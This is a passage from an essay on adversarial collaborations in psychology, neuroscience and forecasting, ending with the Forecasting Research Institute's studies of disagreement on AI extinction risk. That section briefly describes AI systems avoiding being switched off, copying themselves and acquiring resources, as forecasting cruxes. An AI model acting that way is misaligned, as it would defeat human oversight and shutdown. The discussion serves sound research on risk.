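Kahneman later had a dispute of his own that came closer to a full resolution. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that people's day-to-day happiness rose with income but levelled off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, found no such plateau in over a million reports from people in the United States about how they felt at the moment. Happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so an increase from $40,000 to $80,000 went with the same gain as one from $80,000 to $160,000.

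Matthew Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers, who had been the arbiter in the Linda dispute. Their 2023 paper, *Income and Emotional Well-Being*, found the plateau only among the least happy 20% of people. This group's happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then stopped rising, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. In the middle of the happiness range it rose steadily, and among the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000. The flattening at the bottom and the acceleration at the top roughly cancelled out, so Killingsworth had seen a straight line.

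Kahneman and Deaton had seen a plateau because their questions could not distinguish moderately happy people from very happy ones, so they had mostly been measuring unhappiness without realising it. Suppose a survey asks only whether people felt happy yesterday, and 80 out of 100 say yes. A higher income may make those 80 happier still, but they can only say yes again, so any increase in the total has to come from the other 20.

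As in the goal-setting dispute, both sides had correctly measured different things under the same name. But this time the rivals needed no new experiment, because existing data could explain the conflict. Neither side had thought to check whether income changed the spread of happiness as well as its average. Their agreement concerns only a correlation, so it doesn't show how much happier a pay rise would make anyone. Deaton took no part, and a note in Killingsworth and Kahneman's paper warns readers not to assume that he endorses its conclusions.

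### Political rigidity

In one collaboration on political psychology, the parties agreed on a test but not on what would count as passing it. Some psychologists believe that conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, others that the two groups are about equally rigid, and still others that people at both extremes are more rigid than moderates. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought members of all three camps together in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*.

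They began by listing 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity. Each adversary rated every measure and could object to any that seemed flawed or politically slanted. The only measure that everyone considered good was how far people change a belief when they see evidence. The team then wrote pairs of political statements, one flattering to each side. In one pair, the first statement was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors. The team tested the statements and the sources on about 2,000 people and kept those that all the adversaries considered fair.

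Across the two main studies, 6,181 participants rated a statement's accuracy from 0 to 100, read evidence for it, and rated it again. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points towards the evidence and conservatives moved 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. People with more extreme views moved slightly less than moderates, by roughly one to one and a half points for each standard deviation of extremity.

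The adversaries agreed on the numbers and their direction, and that differences this small were of doubtful practical use, but they could not agree on which theory the results supported. Those who thought conservatives more rigid could point out that the difference went the same way in both studies, despite materials chosen to favour neither side. Those who expected symmetry could reply that a gap of two or three points on such a scale is close to nothing, and that several measures of conservatism showed no clear effect. Each camp could keep its theory because Bowes and colleagues had deliberately not decided beforehand how large a difference would have to be to matter. Earlier research offered no obvious threshold, and they wanted to interpret the results together.

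Finding a measure that everyone accepts can also narrow the question. The results don't cover the other 43 measures, some of which might have shown larger differences, and Bowes and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions would almost certainly give different results. Even the remaining measure is open to question, because the "evidence" in the first study was a single sentence reporting that researchers at a named university had found the statement to be true. Someone who already knew a lot about the subject might sensibly have changed their rating very little, and Bowes and colleagues would have counted this as rigidity.

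### Minority salience and an AI assistant

In June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues reported a case with a clearer result in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. People who look at a display of many faces tend to overestimate the percentage that belong to a minority. Two camps of researchers had disagreed about whether people overestimate even more when the group is also a minority where they live.

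The team used large language models to extract and organise the competing claims, identify the central disagreements and suggest initial experimental designs. The researchers then refined these into two preregistered experiments that varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. Varying both matters because faces from one group might simply be easier to notice. If the same faces seem more numerous to people from places where that group is rare than to those from places where it is common, the faces alone can't explain the difference.

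People overestimated how many of the faces belonged to the minority group, and did so more when that group was also a minority in their community. The results brought the two camps closer in how confident they were about the main hypotheses. Both camps had helped design the research, and the data favoured one answer.

The team did not compare its project with one done without AI, so how much the AI contributed is unknown. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues suggest that the tool can make it easier to work together and make the process seem fairer, since it has no theory of its own to defend. It did some of the work that Latham and Erez had done in conversation with Locke. But Latham and Erez also found differences that their articles did not fully describe, and a model given only the published papers could easily miss them.

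### How often the adversaries change their minds

These cases might give too favourable an impression, because people are more likely to write about collaborations that produced something. To find out what usually happens, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 of them, from 13 projects, answered a survey or gave an interview. Of those 29, 27 said they would take part in another, although nine of the 27 had reservations. Most thought the joint work was better than their other research, and nobody thought it was worse.

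They were less clear about whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One of the last group said the studies had shown when each side's intuition held, and another objected that scientists' beliefs were irrelevant to science. The question was whether "either of you" had shifted, so a scholar who said yes might have meant their opponent. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the other side had moved towards them.

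None of the 29 said that the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not changed position enough. Isch and colleagues offer several explanations. People whose theories did well may have been more willing to answer the survey. Scholars who suspect that their theory is weak may avoid joint tests. Or adversaries may still interpret results in their own favour after agreeing to the design, much as Kahneman and Treisman had done.

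Their other explanation is that most projects had no loser. The three arbiters who answered the survey supported this. One, who had overseen several collaborations, had never seen anybody change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not called for it because they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated. The goal-setting, income and Linda disputes fit this description well. When both sides are partly right, they should move a little towards the middle rather than convert completely.

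This probably explains much of the pattern, but it doesn't easily explain the five complaints. Those five evidently believed that their opponents should have changed their minds more, given the evidence. If they were right, some of their opponents should have been able to say that the results had gone against them. Perhaps those opponents were among the 58 who did not reply. Otherwise, either the five misread mixed results or their opponents failed to admit defeat.

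The survey has a larger gap, because everyone who answered came from a project that had led to a publication or was close to one. Isch and colleagues had identified one failed collaboration, whose members ended up publishing separately, but nobody who had abandoned a project responded. Other failures will have left no public record. The missing projects probably include many in which the parties could not agree on a test, fell out, or lost interest when the data looked bad for one of them. If one scholar gave up for every one who finished a collaboration, and none of those who gave up had seen any beliefs shift, the 34% would fall to 17% of all those who started.

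Even the successful projects relied on people's memories of what they had believed beforehand, sometimes decades earlier. Isch and colleagues recommend asking participants for their views before and after a project, which would show whose views changed and by how much. Repeated collaboration may also achieve more than a single paper. *How Do Scientific Views Change?* (Cowan and colleagues, 2020) describes several years of joint experiments on working memory by three laboratories with different theories. Cowan and colleagues don't expect senior researchers to abandon a favoured theory for a rival's. But as the shared findings accumulate, every theory has to account for the same results, so the theories grow more alike.

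Kahneman expected the problem to persist even under much stricter rules. In his lecture he described large collaborations on theories of consciousness, in which neutral laboratories collected the data and the theorists had to promise to take unfavourable results seriously. He predicted that the theorists would break this promise.

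## Two theories of consciousness put to a joint test

The collaborations that Kahneman described belong to a Templeton World Charity Foundation programme of five contests between theories of consciousness. The first, Cogitate, led by the neuroscientists Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, compared global neuronal workspace theory with integrated information theory (IIT). After seven years' work, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the main results in Nature.

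Until then, supporters of each theory had mostly run their own experiments. Mudrik (2025) cites an analysis of this literature which found that the theory a study would support could be predicted from its methods alone, regardless of its results.

### What the two theories predict

According to global neuronal workspace theory, specialised brain circuits process a great deal of information unconsciously. Some of it becomes conscious when the workspace, a network that spans much of the cortex, amplifies and broadcasts it. Stanislas Dehaene, who developed the theory and represented it in Cogitate, expected a brief surge of activity, called ignition, in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. Ignition updates the workspace, so it should occur when a picture appears and again when it disappears. In between, the brain can store the content without sustained activity.

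IIT derives the physical requirements for consciousness from features that every experience has, such as being unified and specific. According to the theory, a conscious system must be a network whose parts influence one another so thoroughly that the whole can't be reduced to separate pieces. A number called phi measures how irreducible the network is. Giulio Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly, who represented IIT, think phi is probably highest at the back of the cortex, where neurons form dense, grid-like connections. They identify an experience with the network's structure of causes and effects, so they expect activity at the back of the cortex to last as long as the experience, and the areas involved to stay synchronised.

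### The experiment

The 256 participants watched clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, one at a time. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forward. Before each block, the experimenters named two targets, such as a particular face and object, and participants pressed a button when they saw either. When the targets were a face and an object, letters and symbols were irrelevant to the task. A brain response that comes from seeing rather than from doing the task should occur for them too.

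The researchers scanned 120 participants with functional MRI, which locates brain activity well but is slow. They recorded another 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields within milliseconds but locates their sources imprecisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains. The electrodes are fast and precise but cover only the places where surgeons put them.

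The theorists approved in advance the predictions, the criteria for passing and the meaning of each outcome, and the team registered them publicly. Researchers committed to neither theory were to collect and analyse the data. This separation was not quite complete, because ARC-COGITATE's web page of the same title lists Boly as head of one of the three sites that recorded from implanted electrodes.

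### The predictions and their outcomes

| Question | Workspace prediction | Outcome | IIT prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain carry information about the picture? | Prefrontal cortex carries both its category and its orientation | Category yes, orientation mostly no | The back of the cortex carries most, and prefrontal cortex adds nothing | As predicted, but not a critical test |
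| What happens while the picture stays on? | Prefrontal surges when it appears and disappears | Only when it appears | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Yes for category, no for orientation |
| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal cortex and face or object areas, briefly | Not on the registered measure, but yes on another | Early visual areas and face or object areas, throughout | Only briefly |

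To find out where the brain carries information, the researchers trained a computer program to identify what a person was looking at from recordings of their brain activity. With the implanted electrodes, it distinguished faces from objects more than 95% of the time using activity at the back of the brain, and about 70% of the time using prefrontal activity, where chance is 50%. It could also identify which way a face was turned using electrodes at the back of the brain, but not using prefrontal ones. With MEG recordings of prefrontal cortex, it identified the direction 35% of the time, where chance is 33%, and even that may have been signal leaking from elsewhere. The researchers also found no prefrontal trace of which particular face or object a person saw. Prefrontal cortex may handle only abstract categories, but then it does not broadcast everything people are conscious of.

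The workspace theory did worse on its prediction about what happens when a picture disappears. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pattern of responding both when it appeared and when it disappeared. A looser search found one electrode, which responded earlier than predicted. Ten electrodes in visual areas did show the pattern, so the analysis could detect it.

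IIT passed this test, since 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active as long as the picture was on the screen. But information about the direction of a face faded after half a second, while the face was still showing.

IIT failed the third test. Its proponents had predicted that areas specialised for faces or objects would stay synchronised with V1 and V2, the first visual areas of the cortex, in a fast rhythm called gamma. The implanted electrodes showed synchrony for less than 0.75 seconds, at lower frequencies, and most of it occurred only because both areas were reacting to the same picture. The registered measure did not support the workspace theory either, but an exploratory measure showed brief connections between prefrontal cortex and the face and object areas at about the time the theory predicts.

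The passes mean less than the failures because Ferrante and colleagues set lenient criteria, under which a theory could pass a test based on one type of picture or one feature. Only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces stayed active as IIT predicts, yet this result helped IIT pass.

### How the theorists responded

All the researchers had agreed beforehand to accept the outcome, according to the Bernstein Network, a German neuroscience organisation. Neither side disputed that its predicted response was missing, and each admitted that this was a problem, but each also had an explanation that let it keep its theory. *Temporal Crossroads* (Lepauvre, 2025), a doctoral thesis by a member of the Cogitate team, reprints both sides' replies to an earlier version of the paper.

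Tononi, Koch and Boly wrote that the results "corroborate IIT's overall claim" that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. They thought the missing synchrony was quite possibly due to a shortage of electrodes, since the patients had only 12 in V1 and V2, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted.

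Dehaene emphasised that prefrontal cortex responded to faces and objects even when they were irrelevant to the task. He conceded that some results challenged his theory but wrote that they "do not seem insurmountable". He suggested that participants might have noticed each picture briefly and then let their thoughts wander, so that they never became conscious of its disappearance. They might also not have noticed which way the pictures faced. Finally, prefrontal neurons with different roles are so intermingled that an electrode pooling signals from tens of thousands of them could miss the code.

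The first of Dehaene's explanations predates the results. In *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) had written that ignition should follow the end of a picture "if this offset is consciously detected". But the agreed criterion rested on the assumption that people would detect it. Ferrante and colleagues found the missing response especially surprising because replacing a picture with a blank screen so clearly changes what a person sees.

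### Why a failed prediction need not refute a theory

A theory of consciousness predicts an electrode reading only when combined with other assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary assumptions. To derive a prediction, Dehaene had to assume that people notice when a picture disappears, that the workspace depends on prefrontal cortex, and that the instruments can detect a response there. A missing response therefore shows only that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false.

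An example with invented numbers shows how differently two reasonable people can take the same result. Suppose that a supporter is 90% sure of a theory and, independently, 60% sure that people notice the picture disappear. If both are true, a response must occur. In every other case, the chance of seeing no response is the same. When no response occurs, the supporter's confidence in the theory should become

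(0.9 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) = 78%.

The supporter's confidence in the assumption that people noticed drops much further, from 60% to 13%. A neutral onlooker also starts with 60% confidence in the assumption, but only 50% in the theory. After the result, these fall to 43% for the assumption and 29% for the theory. Both people follow the same rule, but the supporter mostly blames the assumption, while the onlooker loses somewhat more confidence in the theory.

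This kind of defence is reasonable as long as somebody then tests the assumption. In this example, if the test showed that people did notice, the supporter and the onlooker would both have to give up the theory, however sure of it they had been.

### Did people notice the pictures disappear?

Lepauvre tested Dehaene's explanation using the well-known finding in psychology that people respond more slowly to a second event if they are still dealing with a first. Twenty-one people watched the same pictures while judging whether a tone was high or low. The tone sounded just as a picture appeared or disappeared, or up to 466 milliseconds later. If people consciously register an event, they should be slower to judge a tone that coincides with it. Lepauvre preregistered the prediction that people would be slower when a picture appeared but not when it disappeared.

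When a non-target picture appeared, it slowed people by 110 to 120 milliseconds. The disappearance of a half-second picture had no clear effect, but people were about 20 milliseconds slower when a one-second picture disappeared and 40 milliseconds slower when the longest pictures did. Lepauvre thinks only some of the trials were affected. The study's preprint, *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period*, describes the effect of a picture's disappearance as markedly weaker and less consistent than the effect of its appearance.

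Dehaene was therefore partly right. If people register the end of a picture only now and then, the average prefrontal response could be too small to detect. But they seem to register it more often than his explanation suggested, and when they do, the workspace theory still requires a prefrontal response.

The test also depends on the assumption that people are slow because the first event is occupying the workspace. A supporter of IIT could reply that the delay comes from a bottleneck in making decisions, and that people saw the picture the whole time.

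### The follow-up in monkeys and mice

Another joint test should make some of these explanations harder to use. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on macaques and mice. Its authors include Koch and Tononi for IIT and Lionel Naccache, a long-standing proponent of the workspace theory.

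They plan to record from individual neurons, which should address Dehaene's worry that electrodes pool too many cells. They will also interfere with prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in the monkeys and light that silences neurons in the mice. This should change the information that areas further back carry about what the animal sees or hears if the workspace theory is right, and leave it intact if IIT is right. Recordings from people looking at pictures can't show whether prefrontal activity is necessary, and Dehaene had said he was eager to see causal experiments of this kind.

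The workspace prediction has changed since 2023, when the theory's proponents expected ignition at the end of a picture, provided people noticed it, and silent storage while the picture was on. According to Gibbons and colleagues, ignition at the end "is not a direct prediction", and the workspace should keep the content active for as long as the animal is conscious of it. Different people spoke for the theory each time, and the new version is bolder in one respect. But to pass the timing test, the theory needs prefrontal and parietal cortex to carry information only around the start of the stimulus. IIT's proponents have kept their prediction of sustained synchrony, so if it fails again with better recordings, they will find it harder to attribute the failure to having too few electrodes.

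Scientists should be free to revise a theory when a prediction fails. In Nautilus' *Finding the Neural Correlates to Consciousness Is Still a Good Bet*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth likes the rule that theorists must commit to their predictions in advance, because nobody can then pretend that a revised theory had predicted the result all along. Anyone can compare the 2023 and 2026 protocols to see what changed.

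Gibbons and colleagues assume that the animals in the new experiments consciously perceive the stimuli, which are conspicuous and long-lasting. But if the prefrontal response is missing, a defender of the workspace theory could still give one of the old explanations, that the animals had stopped paying attention.

### Whether the predictions were central to the theories

Many critics thought Cogitate had tested the wrong things. Ferrante and colleagues themselves accepted that either theory's mathematical or computational core is difficult to test directly; nobody can currently calculate phi for a human brain, for example. They instead tested claims about where and when the relevant activity occurs, and acknowledged that a theorist could change these claims and keep the core.

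Dehaene gave IIT little credit for correctly predicting that visual areas would stay active while a picture is on the screen. He argued that any physiologist would expect this, because neurons in those areas respond selectively even under general anaesthesia.

Defenders of the workspace theory made a similar complaint about how it was tested. According to *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, a reply to the Nature paper, the theory's most central predictions concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, but Cogitate showed people only clearly visible pictures. The objection is fair, but Dehaene had endorsed the design. Melloni and colleagues had also planned a second experiment that distracts people so they miss some pictures that are physically as strong as the ones they see.

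The dispute became much more hostile in September 2023, three months after the team first presented its results, when 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated the theory as a leading one with experimental support. They argued that Cogitate had tested only certain theorists' predictions, which did not really follow from IIT's core ideas. The New York Times (2025) wrote that the project had run into the "sharp-elbowed conflicts" its organisers had hoped to avoid.

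The signatories had a point about location. Melloni and colleagues call it an "auxiliary prediction" of IIT that consciousness depends mainly on the back of the cortex. Ferrante and colleagues point out that many other theories make the same prediction, so passing a test of location gives little support to IIT in particular. But the prediction about synchrony was more distinctive, and IIT's proponents had based it on their account of how the parts of an experience are bound together. IIT failed that test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing could count against the theory. The dispute over whether to call IIT pseudoscience is partly verbal, because people can agree that nobody can yet measure phi in a brain and that some claims associated with IIT are testable, and still disagree about the label.

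Some of the workspace theory's rivals also predict that prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, conclude that a failed test of this kind counts against "a class of prediction" rather than a particular theory. They recommend looking for measurements where the theories predict opposite results.

### Whether onlookers changed their minds

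Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* reports that Kahneman advised the Cogitate team early on not to expect the results to change anyone's mind, even if they clearly favoured one theory. Seth argues in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* that the field can progress anyway, because "the rest of us might change our views". The invented example above gives one reason to expect this, which is that people who start out less committed to a theory have less reason to blame something else when it fails. They also have less to lose by admitting it was wrong.

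There is hardly any evidence that this has happened. Researchers could find out by asking uninvolved colleagues how confident they were in each theory before and after the results. A survey of 166 consciousness researchers at conferences in 2018 and 2019 could serve as a baseline, but nobody seems to have published a comparable one since. Two months after the first results, Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reported that scientists still took more than 20 theories seriously. The open letter shows that many researchers held strong views about IIT, but not that the experiment had changed them, and some signatories may have rejected the theory for years.

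Cogitate also differed from the cases Kahneman's advice was about. Each theory failed a prediction that its own proponents had called critical, and the neutral researchers declined to name a winner, inviting readers to weigh the evidence themselves. A reader who did so might reasonably have become less confident in both theories without shifting towards either one.

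## Forecasters and AI experts on extinction risk: the search for cruxes

Unlike the consciousness theorists, people who disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100 can't run an experiment to settle the question, and if they wait for the answer, they may learn it too late. They can still compare reasons, put numbers on their beliefs and look for earlier events that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has asked them to do all three.

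### The 2022 tournament

In an ordinary forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because feedback is slow and early signs of the long-run outcome are hard to find.

From June to October of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded its 169 participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments.

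The groups still disagreed despite the rewards for persuasion. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Yet the groups had often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

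Some readers blamed the tournament. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and doubted they could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Others thought the experts had spent too much time talking to people who shared their views.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a follow-up on AI alone, an adversarial collaboration that used forecasts instead of experiments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in full in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and published it in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

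The organisers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued well for their forecasts. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's charitable funder.

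The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. Each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes together. Most of the sceptics also questioned outside experts on AI risk in three one-hour sessions.

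| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Lowest and highest at the end | 0.0001% and 2% | 2.4% and 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer, but persuasion explains little of this. In a group of eleven, the median is one person's forecast. The same concerned participant held the median forecast at the start and at the end, and lowered it from 25% to 20% because people had begun to take AI risk more seriously than expected. OpenAI's GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were reacting to it. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them for similar reasons, and none raised theirs. The sceptics' mean fell even though their median rose.

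Arguments did change a few people's forecasts. One concerned participant went from 65% to 55% after forum discussions about futures in which AI takes control but doesn't kill everyone at once. Another lowered their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* had been less harmful to other human species than they had assumed. One sceptic went from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about a dangerous period in which AI systems have growing control over people but are not yet clearly superior. Another doubled a very low forecast simply because most other people's were higher, which resembles the reasoning in Aumann's agreement theorem.

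### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. This suggests that they didn't disagree because they had never properly heard the other side, since each group would then have struggled to state the other's case. Both groups understood the sceptics to be saying that extinction would require many things to go wrong and that the case for it is mostly theoretical. For the concerned side, both groups listed the fast progress of AI and the lack of a known solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They also listed instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

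Rosenberg and colleagues describe this evidence that the two groups understood each other's arguments as "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them or had its facts wrong.

Ezra Karger, one of the project's leaders, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he saw no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours, though the project's results don't rule it out. By contrast, many people who read a correct argument about the Paul and Linda logic puzzle changed their minds within minutes, because they could check every step. People can follow every step of an argument about the year 2100 and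 still doubt that events will turn out as it predicts.

### How to measure a crux

The groups might also have disagreed about the risk by 2100 because they expected different things in the next few years. In that case, their views would converge as events unfolded, so the organisers asked participants to look for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030.

People who argue about AI risk already had an informal way to do this, called double crux. Each of two people names a belief that would change their mind about the main question if it turned out to be false, and they look for a single point that could change either person's mind. For example, two sisters who disagree about whether to sell their parents' house might find that each would keep it if the roof is sound and sell it if it isn't. They can then settle the disagreement by having a roofer inspect the roof.

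The informal method takes no account of how likely a crux is to change anyone's mind. Someone might abandon a belief if the Moon turned out to be hollow, but there is no point in waiting for that. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore weight each change of mind by its probability. Suppose that a person puts the chance of catastrophe at *u* and the chance of some earlier event at *c*. She would move to *u₁* if the event happened and to *u₀* if it didn't. The value of information, for her, is

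*c* × *D*(*u₁*, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*u₀*, *u*),

where *D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

*D* is how much she can expect her score to improve, under a logarithmic scoring rule, if she replaces an old forecast *q* with a better-informed forecast *p*. It gives more weight than simple subtraction does to changes between very small probabilities. From the best possible crux, she would learn for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, so Rosenberg and colleagues express each result as a percentage of the value of that crux.

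The most informative question in the set was worth 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate these values with two imaginary people, each with a crux that has a 20% chance of happening. The example is instructive if both have the same crux in mind.

| | Now | If it happens (20%) | If it doesn't (80%) | Weighted average |
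|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 1% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24 | 2.8 | 29.3 | 24 |

An event might reassure the concerned person and alarm the sceptic. For example, a test that catches a dangerous AI system in time would show the concerned person that tests work and the sceptic that such systems exist. If this happens, the two will nearly agree. But it probably won't happen, and they will then be further apart than they are now. Averaged over both outcomes, the gap stays at 24 points.

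A coherent forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold in the future, weighted by how likely each is. If it doesn't, she should change her forecast now. On a call during the project, one sceptic estimated a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then realised that the forecast must already be too low and multiplied it by ten.

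If two people also agree on how likely the event is, their averages use the same weights, so they cannot expect the gap between them to shrink. They can expect it to grow if the event would make them swap sides. People can therefore expect a question to bring them closer only if they disagree about its answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues look for cruxes with a measure called the value of discrimination. They define the disagreement between forecasts *a* and *b* as *D*(*a*, *b*) + *D*(*b*, *a*), and subtract the disagreement expected once the crux question is resolved from the current disagreement. The result is positive for a convergent crux, which is expected to reduce disagreement, and negative for a divergent crux, which is expected to increase it. When two people assign different probabilities to the crux event, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds.

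In one of their examples, Alice puts the chance of an AI disaster at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%. Bob would also say 60% if someone built artificial general intelligence (AI as broadly capable as a person), but he thinks the chance of that is only 1%, while Alice thinks it is 99%. If they take 50% as a compromise on whether it will be built, they can expect their disagreement to shrink by roughly half, because they will agree completely if it is built and remain about as far apart as before if it isn't.

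### The best crux they found

None of the real cruxes came close to that. The organisers and participants thought of about 250, made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four questions that were developed in more detail. The best convergent crux was whether an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. It was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

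The following figures come from the pair in the middle of the ranking, to whom Rosenberg and colleagues gave the names Blake and Yael.

| | Chance that testers find these abilities | Chance of catastrophe now | If they do | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

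The compromise probability is about 22%, which gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic measure, the crux removes 5.35% of the disagreement. (Rosenberg and colleagues give the expected gap as 21.48 points, apparently by taking 5.35% off 22.7.)

Even this small gain depends on the compromise. Only Yael's estimate would change much, and by Yael's own odds the possible rises and falls cancel out. The expected gap narrows only because the calculation uses a lower probability than Yael's that testers will find the dangerous abilities. If they do find them, this pair will disagree more.

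The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their forecast tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The sceptics apparently agreed that these abilities would be a bad sign, but they thought anyone was unlikely to find them by 2030. In any case, someone at 0.1% can coherently give at most a 10% chance to their forecast ever rising to 1%, because a higher chance would imply a higher forecast today.

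Several popular topics were not cruxes. Neither faster American economic growth by 2030 nor a law requiring tests of AI systems before release would change the median forecast in either group. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance of explosive growth, in which the world economy expands by more than 15% in a year by 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2%. But across both groups, ten people would worry more if it happened, eight would worry less, and four would not change their forecast. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, and others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

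Some of these answers were unstable. One question asked about two AI disasters, the second much deadlier than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said these would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. When the group spent about an hour on nearly the same question, its median was 17%, lower than its forecast without any disaster. One person gave 90% and another 6%.

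### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. The median sceptic put the probability at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%. The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including human extinction, AI halving the population, and AI causing a collapse in human well-being.

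| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The columns do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics and long delays before businesses and governments adopt new systems. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

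Karger regards this as significant evidence that the groups differ in their long-run expectations. The forecasts do show that, but the groups also disagree widely about extinction itself. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. Their totals for the wider set of outcomes are close partly because that set includes less extreme ones. Nobody has shown that people can forecast well this far ahead, and most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years.

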